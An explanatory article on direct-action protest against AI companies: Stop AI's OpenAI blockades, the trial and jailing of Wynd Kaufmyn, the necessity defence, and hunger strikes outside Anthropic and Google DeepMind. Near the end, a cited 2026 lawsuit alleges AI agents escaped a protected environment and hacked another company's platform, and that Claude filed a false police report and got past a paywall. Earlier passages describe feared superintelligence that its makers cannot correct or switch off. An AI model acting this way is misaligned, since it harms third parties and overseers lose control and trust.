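# Direct-Action Protest Against AI Companies: Blockades, Hunger Strikes and Their Effects

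## Who the protesters are and what they want

Direct-action protest against AI companies is a small branch of activism that obstructs the firms building the most advanced AI systems or presses them in person to stop. It took shape in San Francisco in 2024. Since then, protesters have sat in front of the gates of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and chained its doors shut. Others have gone on hunger strike outside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic first sold shares to the public, more than 100 people demonstrated at its headquarters and police arrested at least four for blocking the front doors, according to Pho (2026), in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*.

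Nearly all of the protesters are outside activists, meaning they are not employees, directors or contractors of the company they protest against. For years, most people who feared advanced AI instead took jobs in the laboratories, in government or at think tanks and argued for caution from there. *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, a Transformer newsletter article on the turn towards street protest, calls this approach the "inside game".

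### Why they fear superintelligence

The founders of the protest groups fear superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task. They argue that because companies train AI systems on data and test the results, rather than writing their goals line by line, they cannot be sure what a system will pursue in a situation they never tested. A weak system's makers can correct it or switch it off, but if a system can out-plan its makers, even a slightly wrong goal could be fatal. Morgan (2026), in a profile of the movement, retells the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and which gets rid of human beings in the process. The founders see the danger as urgent because recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors, could take AI from roughly human ability to superintelligence before anyone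 had time to react.

The bluntest warning comes from the campaign named after *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by the AI theorists Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. *March to Stop Superintelligence*, its call to a demonstration in Washington, predicts that if anybody builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die".

Stop AI, the group behind the OpenAI blockades, said in an October 2024 press release that artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI that matches people across the board), had a more than 99 per cent chance of causing extinction, because nobody can prove by experiment or mathematics that it would stay safe. But a missing proof of safety leaves the danger unknown, and *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024), by one of the group's organisers, calls the step "a reasoning leap". The organiser defends the figure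 by arguing instead that machines thrive in conditions that kill people, that the machine parts that get copied most will come to predominate whatever goals the designers had, and that no control system can hold back that drift indefinitely. A reader replied that only a fringe minority believes the 99 per cent figure, even among people who worry about AI.

The case for protesting holds even at much lower odds, though, and protesters cite the companies' own leaders to support it. In May 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind publicly ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Stop AI has circulated an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a 25 per cent chance that AI goes "really, really badly". The organiser's 2024 post quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that AI "will probably most likely lead to the end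 of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Altman was joking, and "really badly" includes disasters short of extinction, so protesters somewhat overstate what the two men conceded. The 2023 statement is harder to dismiss because it refers explicitly to extinction.

### From lawful rally to violence

Direct action is protest that tries to obstruct or pressure its target itself, instead of asking an official to act. Civil disobedience is open, non-violent law-breaking meant to change a law, policy or practice. The hunger strikes are the clearest case of direct action that is not civil disobedience.

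Protest tactics vary in how much pressure they put on a company. A lawful rally is at the mild end, with placards, speeches and perhaps a conversation with the police beforehand. A fast outside a company's offices applies more pressure. It need not break any law, and the person fasting bears the physical harm, but it lasts for days or weeks and singles out one company. Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher who fasted outside Google DeepMind in London, told Transformer that a one-day protest puts no pressure on a company, and that pressure comes from "coming every day" and "actually being annoying".

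Blockades, such as sit-ins at gates, chained doors and occupied lobbies, break the law, and participants generally expect arrest, so they are both direct action and civil disobedience. Sabotage of equipment and buildings, which some earlier movements resorted to, is more extreme, and violence against people is the most extreme. The two best-known groups, PauseAI and Stop AI, both condemn violence but disagree about blockades.

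### PauseAI and Stop AI

PauseAI is the older group. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking for a pause in AI development. Two months later Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht, and its members held their first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. The institute is now PauseAI's largest single funder (Goldman 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*). The American branch, PauseAI US, is a separate organisation led by Holly Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology and used to work on wild animal welfare.

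Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter met through PauseAI. Reichstadter had been protesting for years. In 2022 he fasted for two weeks outside a Florida mayor's offices over climate change, then spent 28 hours on top of a Washington bridge after the Supreme Court's abortion ruling. Kirchner was organising under the name No AGI, which held a lawful protest with PauseAI US outside OpenAI in February 2024. The two men wanted to chain themselves to OpenAI's doors, but PauseAI's leaders refused to allow it. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. Kirchner and Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024.

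In its written proposal, Stop AI argues that people should act as if AGI is near, because wrongly assuming it is distant would be catastrophic, while wrongly assuming it is near would do little harm. On this view, the danger justifies breaking the law, and a criminal record matters little by comparison. The group also reasons that arrests show the public that someone takes the danger seriously, and that a trial would let a jury consider the risk of extinction. The defendants planned to plead necessity, meaning that they committed a crime to prevent a greater and imminent harm.

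Stop AI gives two accounts of how blockades would lead to a ban, and they are hard to reconcile. One is that a small group could "very easily" stop AGI by repeatedly barricading offices and data centres. The other is that blockades would recruit more protesters. Citing the political scientist Erica Chenoweth's research on non-violent campaigns against governments, the group aims to bring 3.5 per cent of the population into peaceful protest, or about twelve million people in the United States. The organiser who explained the 2024 blockade did not believe that a few people could stop AGI alone or that it was a year away. They wanted to be "a thorn in OpenAI's side" and expected many communities acting together to do most of the work.

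PauseAI's reasons for keeping its protests lawful are mostly about credibility. It tells members that because outsiders often dismiss its concerns as crazy, they "need to be extra careful to not look crazy". Its code of conduct for protesters requires them to obey all applicable laws and calls violence the quickest way to undermine the message. After the security scare at OpenAI that WIRED reported in November 2025, PauseAI US said in a statement that it arranges protests with the authorities, turns away signs with imagery such as blood, and gives one volunteer the job of keeping the pavement clear. Elmore also argues from principle, saying she wants "democratic change through democratic means".

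Stop AI's argument that urgency justifies breaking the law holds only if doing so doesn't harm the cause in the meantime. PauseAI thinks it does considerable harm. Neither group offers much evidence. Stop AI's favourite precedent is the British climate group Just Stop Oil, but that example shows at most that a government agreed to a demand after activists had blocked roads for it.

The two groups' written demands are closer than their names suggest. PauseAI (2024) proposes a treaty among all members of the United Nations and an agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear programmes, that would have to approve large training runs. Nobody could train a general system more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's model of March 2023, without a guarantee of safety. One test of "more powerful" is the use of more than 10^25 arithmetic operations in training. Stop AI's proposal starts with the same threshold,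 but it would also have governments destroy existing models at or above GPT-4's level and permanently ban new ones, then lower the limit to 10^12 operations, ten trillion times less. Stop AI accepts that this could bring down infrastructure, which it prefers to extinction. It would also ban AI-generated text, images, audio and video.

PauseAI calls for a pause and Stop AI for a ban because they differ on whether advanced AI can ever be made safe. PauseAI leaves the question open and concedes that the pause should be permanent if safety is impossible. Stop AI has concluded that it is, and demands that regulators believe this too. On social media, Stop AI now asks for a permanent global ban on superintelligence, which is much easier to defend than a ban on every AI system since GPT-4.

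### Later groups and other motives

Several newer groups share the fear of extinction. Stop the AI Race organises lawful marches on the companies. Its single demand is that the chief executive of every major laboratory publicly commit to pausing if all the others credibly do the same. In its call for a March 2026 march, the group credited Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind with taking the first step (Stop The AI Race, 2026). The novelist Robin Sloan joined a later march because companies could conceivably meet the demand, and would have stayed away from a protest against AI in general. David Krueger of the University of Montreal launched Evitable in 2025 to "inform and organize the public" against the race to superintelligence, as he wrote in *AI is not inevitable*.

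Other protesters have different grievances. In August 2026 the Sunrise Movement, a climate group, and QuitGPT, which campaigns against AI, brought more than 30 students into the lobby of the Washington building where OpenAI has a lobbying office. The students held signs accusing OpenAI of buying senators, and one organiser spoke of jobs after college, clean drinking water and elections "bought by Big Tech" (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*). Irreplaceable, which climate activists, civil rights leaders and trade unionists founded the same month, wants federal legislation and a freeze on AI development. About two dozen people attended its October rally outside OpenAI, with placards about water and data centres (KQED, 2026, *Freeze AI Now*). Earlier in the year, a crowd at OpenAI's headquarters chanted against "robot war" and surveillance, according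 to Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine*.

The camps increasingly march together. Before the July 2026 march in San Francisco, Trazzi expected about 200 people from 13 groups, and quoted the blogger Scott Alexander's forecast that half would come from "random anti-data-center-type groups". Stop AI has also moved toward a broader message. Matthew Hall, whom members elected leader in autumn 2025, thought that frightened people "just kind of shut down". Wynd Kaufmyn, another of its leaders, told Morgan that the group did not want its message "to be all doom". Kaufmyn herself objects that corporations run the world. The size of a crowd outside an AI company is therefore weak evidence of how many people in it expect superintelligence to kill them.

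### Main actions, October 2024 to December 2026

- 21 October 2024: the date Stop AI set for a sit-in at the gate of OpenAI's San Francisco office.
- February 2025: police arrested three Stop AI protesters, Reichstadter among them, for blocking OpenAI's doors, as Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* recounts.
- September 2025: Reichstadter, who had by then left Stop AI, fasted for 30 days outside Anthropic. Trazzi fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind.
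- November 2025: an investigator served Altman with a subpoena on stage, to testify at the trial over the OpenAI blockades.
- 21 November 2025: OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay indoors after an alleged threat by Kirchner, whom Stop AI had just expelled.
- December 2025: Reichstadter went to jail for allegedly breaking a court order to keep away from OpenAI.
- 21 March 2026: Stop the AI Race called a march past the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI.
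- 10 April 2026: an attacker used an incendiary weapon against Altman's home. PauseAI condemned the attack in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), and so did Stop AI.
- 11 July 2026: hundreds marched on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in San Francisco, as Hunter (2026) showed in *Photos*.
- 10 August 2026: police arrested 13 people at the Sunrise Movement and QuitGPT occupation in Washington.
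- August 2026: Kaufmyn, aged 69, reported to jail for a 14-day sentence, the subject of Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026).
- 20 October 2026: Irreplaceable held walkouts in 50 American cities and on college campuses.
- 19 November 2026: protesters blocked Anthropic's headquarters and demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement, according to Focal News' *Four Arrested as Anti-AI Protesters Block Anthropic Headquarters on IPO Day* (2026). Reichstadter was again among those whom police led away.

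## Office blockades and the criminal trial that followed

Stop AI announced its blockades in advance. In October 2024 the group said that members would sit in front of the gate of OpenAI's San Francisco office at noon on the 21st until the police arrested them. They would block the gate again after each release until a judge kept them in jail to await trial, where they would plead necessity. The group thought that if they won, it might be free to block AI offices and data centres as often as it liked, or at least to keep blocking OpenAI until the company stopped causing harm.

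Stop AI wanted the trial, and its plan depended on repetition. A single sit-in has little effect on a company, but people who come back after every arrest are more of a nuisance, and eventually a court has to either tolerate them or try them.

The group expected an acquittal to help it most, but a former appeals court clerk who read the plan online warned the organisers that it would do less than they hoped. A trial court's verdict generally does not bind other courts. Even a binding ruling that the blockades were not a crime might leave the police free to move the protesters away, and OpenAI could still sue them for damages. The clerk also thought the likeliest outcome was "catch and release", in which police clear away a small peaceful group and nobody goes to trial. One of the organisers answered that this was already happening. The organiser had also doubted that one verdict would let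 the group keep blockading indefinitely, but did not expect the courts to ignore repeated blockades.

### The chained door

According to Reichstadter, the blockades of OpenAI ran from October 2024 to February 2025. The blockade that went to trial was on 22 February 2025 at the company's new headquarters in San Francisco's Mission Bay district, 16 days before the mayor spoke at the building's opening. Members of the group were already facing charges over protests in 2024.

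According to KQED, the local public broadcaster, Kirchner announced through a bullhorn that the protesters were going to lock the front door, and invited anyone who agreed to join "this act of civil disobedience". Reichstadter claimed a "right of necessity" to stop an imminent threat to people's lives, then put a steel chain through its handles and locked it. He, Kaufmyn and others sat down in front of the door.

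According to the trial evidence summarised in the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors* (2026), OpenAI called 911 and asked the police to remove the protesters. Officers told the group that they were on private property and could go on protesting if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. The protesters refused. The police gave them citations ordering them to appear in court, and the chains came off the door.

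The two sides hardly disagree about any of this. KQED found that all three people later charged over the blockades, Kirchner, Reichstadter and Kaufmyn, readily admitted obstructing OpenAI's business. Accounts of the method differ slightly. Levy (2025), in *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins*, reported for the radio station KALW that three members chained themselves to the doors to keep employees from getting to work, whereas KQED and the District Attorney both describe a chained door with people sitting in front of it.

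Neither of them recorded how long the door stayed shut, and it probably made little difference to OpenAI, because the blockade fell on a Saturday, when the offices were closed. Even on a working day, locking an office would do little to slow AI development in the short run, because the models are trained in data centres and many staff could work from home. To test its claim that a small group could stop AGI with blockades, Stop AI would have needed to shut working sites day after day, with new volunteers to replace those in jail. According to KQED, the group consisted mostly of a few people who had once lived together in a West Oakland house.

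Reichstadter instead judged the blockades by the publicity and official response they drew. He said they had "gotten attention around the world" and had led to a subpoena for Sam Altman. By that standard, blockading a closed office works nearly as well as blockading an open one. But this theory is much more modest than the one in the group's announcement, and it fits poorly with the necessity plea. The plea requires that the crime be necessary to prevent the harm, and publicity does not prevent harm by itself.

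### From citation to jail

The District Attorney prosecuted Kaufmyn for four misdemeanours, which carried up to a year in jail: interfering with OpenAI's business, trespassing with intent to interfere with it, unlawful assembly, and failing to disperse. The District Attorney's office describes the last charge as a refusal to disperse "at a riot", but neither side describes any rioting. The same section of the Penal Code also covers people who stay at an unlawful assembly after the police tell them to leave.

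In November 2025 a member of the defence team served Altman with a subpoena to testify during his on-stage appearance with the basketball coach Steve Kerr at a San Francisco theatre. Altman's lawyers asked the court to throw out the subpoena. On 21 November, the day of the security scare at OpenAI, Judge Maria Evangelista left that decision to the trial judge and issued a warrant for Kirchner, who had not come to court.

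The trial was due to start on Friday 5 December. On Wednesday, Reichstadter announced on social media that he would keep protesting at OpenAI, although a judge had ordered him to stay away from the building. On Thursday evening he was in the county jail, accused of breaking that order by going back. He was still being held without bond the next day, and the court had postponed the trial until 29 January. This was the only time anyone carried out the plan's promise to keep returning until held, and it came more than a year after the first announced sit-in.

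A judge quashed the Altman subpoena that December, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*. When the case came to trial in 2026, Kaufmyn still hoped to reissue it, and said that calling Altman would be "more than appropriate" if the judge allowed the necessity defence. Altman has publicly described the worst case for AI as "lights out for all of us", and the defence could have used that remark, without calling him, to show that fear of AI is reasonable. His testimony would therefore have been more useful to Stop AI as publicity than as evidence.

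Kaufmyn stood trial alone. The court gave her only a few days' notice, and about 20 members of the group came to her press conference outside City Hall on the first morning. The jury found her guilty on all four counts, and the San Francisco District Attorney announced the verdict on 9 June 2026.

Judge Michael Begert then dismissed the count of interfering with a business "because of first amendment issues", her lawyer Rose Mishaan told reporters, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. The section on interfering with a business exempts people engaged in constitutionally protected activity. The trespass conviction, which also requires intent to interfere with business, remained.

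Begert's sentence had several parts:

- 14 days in jail, of which Kaufmyn would serve seven, because each day inside earned credit for two.
- Fines and fees, which she could settle with 128 hours of community service.
- An order to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters, which Mishaan planned to challenge.

Kaufmyn had guessed that she would get about 30 days, and said she was not worried. The stay-away order probably matters most for the blockade strategy. Stop AI had hoped the trial would give it permission to keep blocking OpenAI, but the order makes it an offence for Kaufmyn to approach the building at all. If she breaks it, a prosecutor has to prove little more than where she was standing, and jail can follow quickly, as it did in Reichstadter's case.

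She reported to jail on 14 August. Speaking from jail in Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity*, she said she had blocked the doors to protest a race towards systems that "will eventually take control" and might kill everyone. She also spoke about surveillance, lost jobs, suicides and Israel's use of AI to find targets in Gaza. The programme introduced her as the first person believed to have gone to prison for protesting against the development of AI.

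By the time of the sentence, Stop AI was already changing its approach. Kaufmyn said the group had begun demonstrating at City Hall because legislators are "the ones that need to stop those companies". She hoped to win over Rafael Mandelman, the president of the city's Board of Supervisors, whom she knew personally. This was a retreat for a group that had set out to shut AI companies by its own efforts. Stop AI had also not built the mass following that its other theory required. Its target was twelve million people, but about 20 joined Kaufmyn to announce the sentence, roughly as many as had come on the first day of the trial.

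Gazetteer SF reported that Kaufmyn was the first member of the group to stand trial in San Francisco, so neither of the other two defendants had faced a jury when she was sentenced. Kirchner had disappeared, and nobody in Stop AI had seen him since the previous winter. At a livestreamed press conference on the first day of her trial, Kaufmyn asked him to get in touch. Reichstadter was out of jail by then and spoke beside her on the steps.

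### The necessity plea, element by element

The textbook case of necessity is a hiker who breaks into an empty cabin to survive a blizzard. In California the defendant has to prove it, although the standard is only that each part is more likely true than not. The state's standard jury instruction has six parts:

- The defendant acted in an emergency, to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to herself or someone else.
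- She had no adequate legal alternative.
- Her acts did not create a greater danger than the one they avoided.
- She actually believed that the acts were necessary to prevent the harm.
- A reasonable person would have believed the same in those circumstances.
- She had not substantially contributed to the emergency.

A judge puts the defence to the jury only if there is substantial evidence for every part of it.

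Kaufmyn could meet some of these requirements with little trouble. She was a retired teacher who had not helped build AI, so she had not contributed to the emergency. Her acts were also far less dangerous than human extinction, even if extinction is unlikely. District Attorney Brooke Jenkins said the verdict rejected the idea that "protesters can endanger public safety as a means to an end". A chained exit can trap people in a fire, but this building was closed, and the summary of the evidence from Jenkins's office does not describe anyone in danger.

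The emergency is much harder to show. Kaufmyn said in November 2025 that she and the others believed there was a credible risk of extinction "within the next one to three years". Courts usually have in mind something like the blizzard, where the harm is hours away. The defence's best reply is that the deadline for preventing a disaster can come long before the disaster. Reichstadter made this argument when he wrote that the days left to end the race were dwindling and that nobody knew which would be the last. If AI systems reach a point after which people can no longer control them, the emergency is the approach of that point.

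This argument is serious but very broad. Anyone who expects a catastrophe with an unknown point of no return could use it to justify breaking the law at any time. Not everyone behind the plan had thought time was so short. The organiser who publicly defended the 2024 blockade wanted to base the necessity plea on harms that OpenAI was already causing. Those harms are easier to prove, but they are much less like an emergency that only a blockade could address.

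The prosecution could argue that the protesters had legal alternatives. The police had told them that they could keep demonstrating on the pavement a few feet away. PauseAI held lawful rallies outside AI companies, and Kaufmyn herself later said that it was lawmakers who needed to act. The defence could answer that an alternative has to be adequate, and that lawful protest had not worked. More than a year had passed since the 2023 open letter asked for a pause, and the companies had gone on to build stronger models. But people often fail to persuade each other in a democracy, and judges are reluctant to treat that as proof that no lawful means exist.

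The prosecution's best answer, though, is that the blockade could not have prevented the harm. A reasonable juror could accept everything Kaufmyn believed about superintelligence and still ask how locking an empty office on a Saturday would stop it. Under the jury instruction, the act must have been necessary to prevent the harm, so even a sincere and well-founded fear is not enough. KQED reported that the defendants were taking the charges to court to raise awareness of their cause. That makes sense as activism, but in a necessity case it comes close to admitting that the blockade was meant to send a message. The defence would have to argue that the blockade was a necessary part of a larger effort that could succeed, and the law rarely allows a necessity defence when a defendant can avert the harm only if millions of other people join in.

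The federal appeals court that covers California turned much the same objection into a rule in *United States v. Schoon* (1991), a case about protesters who had disrupted an Arizona tax office over American policy in El Salvador. It held that the necessity defense is never available to people who break one law, such as trespass, to protest against something else, partly because such a protest is unlikely to stop the harm by itself and because people can always petition Congress. The ruling does not bind California's own courts, where Kaufmyn stood trial, but a prosecutor there can use the same reasoning.

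State precedent also makes the necessity defence difficult for anyone who blocks a lawful business. In *People v. Garziano* (1991), a California appeals court refused the defence to an anti-abortion protester because abortion was legal. Training AI models is legal too. The comparison is imperfect because the court relied on the constitutional protection that abortion had at the time, and building superintelligence has no such protection.

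### Whether the jury considered it

Mishaan intended to argue necessity, but when the trial opened the judge had not yet decided whether to allow it. Kaufmyn guessed that the trial would last about ten days if the judge allowed the argument, and less otherwise.

It is unclear from reports of the verdict what Begert decided. Jenkins did not mention necessity in announcing the conviction, and Gazetteer SF did not report whether Begert told the jurors that they could acquit on that ground. Two details suggest that the jurors heard at least part of the case for necessity. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and one of the best-known researchers to warn about advanced AI, testified as an expert witness, and his testimony would have been far more relevant to whether Kaufmyn's fear was reasonable than to whether she had trespassed. The Israeli news site ynet's *הראשונה בעולם": בת 69 מחתה נגד בינה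 מלאכותית* (2026) also summed up the outcome as the jury not being convinced that the fear justified breaking the law.

That would come close to directly answering the question Stop AI wanted to ask. The group had promised that the trial would put the threat of extinction before "a jury of normal people" for the first time. Letting Russell testify at all was a concession that another court had recently refused. In April 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion from a non-profit, federal judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers sided with lawyers who wanted to keep testimony about extinction from the jury, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios*. "He can testify to the risks I've found credible," she said. The danger of AI was more of a side issue in Musk's case, which was about a company's structure.

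Still, a judge can let jurors hear an expert without letting them use the testimony to reach a verdict. This happened in Washington State in 2016, at the trial of climate activists who had blocked an oil train. The judge allowed their experts to testify about global warming but refused to instruct the jury on necessity. The jury convicted the activists of trespass and acquitted them of obstructing the train. If Begert also refused the instruction, the jurors could not lawfully acquit because of Russell's warning about AI. If he gave it, they considered the necessity defence and rejected it. Kaufmyn seems to have taken the verdict as a rejection, saying that, given what Russell had told the jurors, it made her "disappointed in humans".

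### How climate defendants and the bridge protesters fared

Stop AI took the necessity defence from climate activists, who have had mixed results with it. Their clearest American success came in Boston in 2018, when a judge found 13 people who had obstructed work on a gas pipeline not responsible by reason of necessity. Prosecutors had reduced the criminal charges to civil infractions, so there was no jury. In Minnesota that year, an appeals court let activists who had shut a pipeline valve prepare the defence, but the trial judge acquitted them for lack of evidence before they could present it.

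Ken Ward, who closed a valve on a pipeline in Washington State, was convicted after the judge barred the necessity defence. He won on appeal in 2019, when the court ruled that the jury should have heard it. Perhaps the nearest parallel to Kaufmyn is the 2020 trial in Portland, Oregon, of activists who had built a garden on railway tracks serving an oil terminal. The jury heard the necessity defence and could not agree on a verdict.

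American courts have sometimes let jurors consider necessity in protest cases, and some jurors have been willing to accept it. The climate defendants had two advantages over Kaufmyn, however. Global warming is already under way and measurable, and some of the protesters physically stopped what they objected to by shutting valves so that no oil could flow through the pipes. Jurors have no such direct link between the crime and the harm when protesters block an office door.

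English courts have become less accommodating to climate activists, including Just Stop Oil, the group Stop AI took as its model. In 2023, two Just Stop Oil supporters sprayed orange paint over the Radcliffe Camera, a historic library building in Oxford. According to Just Stop Oil (2026), before their trial in September 2026 the judge ruled out both defences they might have used, which were that a conviction would disproportionately restrict protest and that they had believed the owners would consent. He indicated that he could suspend their sentences if they pleaded guilty, and warned that they might go to prison if a jury convicted them. Both received suspended sentences. Handling a case this way denies activists a platform at trial and gives them a strong reason to plead guilty.

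A case from San Francisco's own courts is a closer comparison for the punishment. In 2024 protesters against American support for Israel stopped traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge, and in July 2026 a jury convicted seven of them. On 21 August, a week after Kaufmyn reported to jail, a judge sentenced the seven to jail time and fines (Kafton 2026, *Golden Gate Bridge protesters receive their sentence*). Prosecutors had also sought felony conspiracy convictions, but those charges were dropped (Hughes 2026, *Golden Gate Bridge protesters get jail time, but felony conspiracy charges dropped*).

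"You are not being sentenced for your beliefs," the judge told the seven bridge protesters. Bobbie Stein, a criminal defence lawyer in the city, called the sentence disproportionately harsh and thought such penalties are meant to discourage peaceful protest. Stein has a professional interest in that view, but Kaufmyn's case makes it hard to dismiss. The bridge protest held up a major road, while the OpenAI protest shut the door of a closed office, and Kaufmyn was jailed too. Anyone planning to obstruct a company or a road in San Francisco now has reason to expect some time in jail, whatever the cause and however small the disruption.

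### Washington and Anthropic

Two later actions did not try to shut a company down. In August 2026, students occupied the lobby of OpenAI's Washington office for two hours under a banner reading "Stop Stealing Our Future" before police arrested 13 of them for unlawful entry, Wilkins reported. The occupation was part of a month of protests in more than 20 states that called on politicians to "Dump Big Tech".

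The target suits the demand better here than it did in San Francisco. The students objected to OpenAI's influence over elected officials, and they went to where the company tries to exert it. They did not need to interrupt anyone's work for long, because their audience was the politicians who deal with OpenAI. They therefore did not face the awkward question in Kaufmyn's trial of how the obstruction was supposed to prevent the harm. Wilkins was writing a day after the occupation, too early to tell whether the politicians took any notice.

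Protesters blocked Anthropic's front doors on 19 November 2026 and demanded that the company stop a particular kind of research. This was closer to Stop AI's original idea, and the event was much bigger, with a second protest in New York. According to KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026), the San Francisco crowd included Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September and accused AI leaders of "gambling with our lives". Others there worried about a financial bubble.

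Anthropic's share sale that day was the largest public offering ever, and trading went ahead. The blockade was no more effective as an obstruction than the one in 2025, but its date gave reporters and investors a reason to notice it.

If anyone arrested at Anthropic pleads necessity, the emergency will be easier to describe than it was for Kaufmyn in February 2025. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed in mid-November for four non-profit organisations against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, opens with a list of incidents from 2026. It alleges that in July hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a protected environment and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI took days to find out. Two other incidents on the list involve Anthropic's Claude, which allegedly submitted a false report to the Philadelphia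 police and got past a paywall to reach vote-count data in Georgia. None of these incidents amounts to extinction, but a defendant can now point to AI systems that have acted outside their makers' control, whereas Kaufmyn had to rely mostly on predictions.

The same lawsuit makes it harder to argue that there was no legal alternative. *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development* (Nagle, 2026) explains that the plaintiffs want a court to freeze the development of the most advanced AI, which is very nearly what the blockaders want. The plaintiffs filed the suit in the San Francisco Superior Court, where Kaufmyn stood trial. One of them is the education fund of Irreplaceable, the coalition that held the October walkouts. A prosecutor could ask why the people at Anthropic's doors did not wait for a ruling. They would presumably answer that a lawsuit can take years, and that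 they do not think there are years left.

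## Hunger strikes outside Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Hunger strikers avoid most of the arrests and trials that followed the blockades, but they put their health at risk. Guido Reichstadter stopped eating outside Anthropic about six months after he chained OpenAI's door. Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet fasted outside Google DeepMind in London that same month, and Elliot Callender began a fast at Anthropic in November 2026.

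No company has fully met any of the hunger strikers' demands. Trazzi has the best claim to a partial success, based on one answer that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, gave an interviewer four months later.

### How a fast is supposed to move a company

The oldest theory of how hunger strikes work is that the target fears being blamed for a death. In old Irish custom, a person with a grievance could "fast on" a debtor, often on the debtor's doorstep. If the faster died, the debtor bore the responsibility, according to Waging Nonviolence's *Rules for (hunger-striking) radicals* (2013). This pressures a target only if it can grant the demand, it believes the faster will keep going, and onlookers would blame it for the death. Under the Irish custom they did, but modern onlookers may well blame the faster or nobody.

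Hunger strikers can apply pressure more easily in prison, because the state is responsible for keeping prisoners alive and cannot simply ignore one who stops eating. *Hunger Strikes by Suffragettes and Irish Republicans, 1909-1923*, an outline of historical research, treats each strike as a contest in which either the prisoner or the authorities can back down, and one of them did in the vast majority of cases. In 1913 the "Cat and Mouse" Act let the British government avoid both a death and a concession by releasing starving prisoners and arresting them again once they had recovered. A company doesn't need such a law because protesters outside its office are already free to go home and eat.

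A fast can also influence people who have no power over the company. Going without food for weeks is painful and hard to fake, so it shows onlookers that at least one person sincerely believes the warning. That could matter to people who hear about the fast and suspect that AI companies talk about danger as a sales pitch. It gives no new evidence about the danger of superintelligence to someone who already thinks the protesters are honest but wrong.

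The employees who walk past a hunger striker every morning are another audience. Trazzi made this argument shortly before his own strike, when others wondered why Reichstadter had picked Anthropic over a more reckless company. Many of Anthropic's staff care about safety, he wrote, so a hunger strike would start more debate there than at a company that cared less. He thought Dario Amodei, who talks about the dangers of AI more than other chief executives do, would look inconsistent if the company acted against the strike. He also expected OpenAI would have removed Reichstadter sooner because of the blockades.

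The appeal to staff can succeed only if some employees already partly agree with the hunger striker and are willing to act, for example by pressing their managers, refusing work or resigning.

### What earlier hunger strikes achieved

*Starving for change* (Scanlan, Cooper Stoll and Lumm, 2008), a study of hunger strikes from 1906 to 2004, found that they were typically small, brief and "relatively successful tactics against the state". Hunger strikes appeal to people with little power and few political opportunities, and they matter partly because they mobilise third parties. Scanlan and colleagues link this to what the political scientist Gene Sharp called "political jiu-jitsu", in which an opponent's harsh treatment of non-violent people turns onlookers against the opponent.

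Like the people in that study, the AI strikers are few and have no say in the decisions they are protesting. But the finding concerns states, where an official can often settle a prisoner's grievance with a signature, and Anthropic can't stop the global AI race that way. The record may also overstate how often hunger strikes succeed, because researchers are less likely to find strikes that failed quietly.

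Irish republican prisoners who went on hunger strike in 1981 failed to win most of their demands but still helped their movement. They wanted the status of political prisoners, and they staggered their starting dates to prolong the crisis. Bobby Sands and nine others died. The British government did not grant political status, but within days of the strike's end it let prisoners wear their own clothes, one of their demands. Waging Nonviolence reports that recruitment to the Irish Republican Army rose after the deaths and that international media became much more sympathetic. But the prisoners already had a large movement behind them, and voters elected Sands to Parliament while he was fasting. Nobody who has fasted over AI has comparable support.

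Gandhi, who fasted 17 times by Waging Nonviolence's count, held one of the better-known fasts against private employers. He fasted during a mill workers' strike in Ahmedabad in 1918, and after three days the owners agreed to arbitration over pay. The owners could afford to settle, and several were his friends. Gandhi later admitted that their friendship had made the fast unfairly coercive. Reichstadter had no such connection to Amodei and was asking for far more than a pay rise.

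A recent British strike, like the Irish one, involved prisoners. Eight pro-Palestinian activists refused food over their long detention before trial and what they saw as a crackdown on dissent. Fox reported for CNN that one of them, Heba Muraisi, went without food for 73 days and another for 66. Al Jazeera's *Prison rights, Elbit's loss* puts "won" in quotation marks when describing the strike's outcome, and its title refers to a setback for the arms company Elbit. Even if the strike did win, it put pressure on a government that was holding the strikers.

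### The strikes of September 2025

Reichstadter, then 45, set up a sign and a folding chair outside Anthropic's San Francisco office on 1 September 2025. That day he gave the lobby's security guard a letter for Amodei asking for a meeting, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London*. He had three demands:

- Anthropic should stop endangering lives through AI development.
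- It should use its resources to halt the global AI race through international negotiations.
- Amodei should explain why he believes he has the right to risk human lives.

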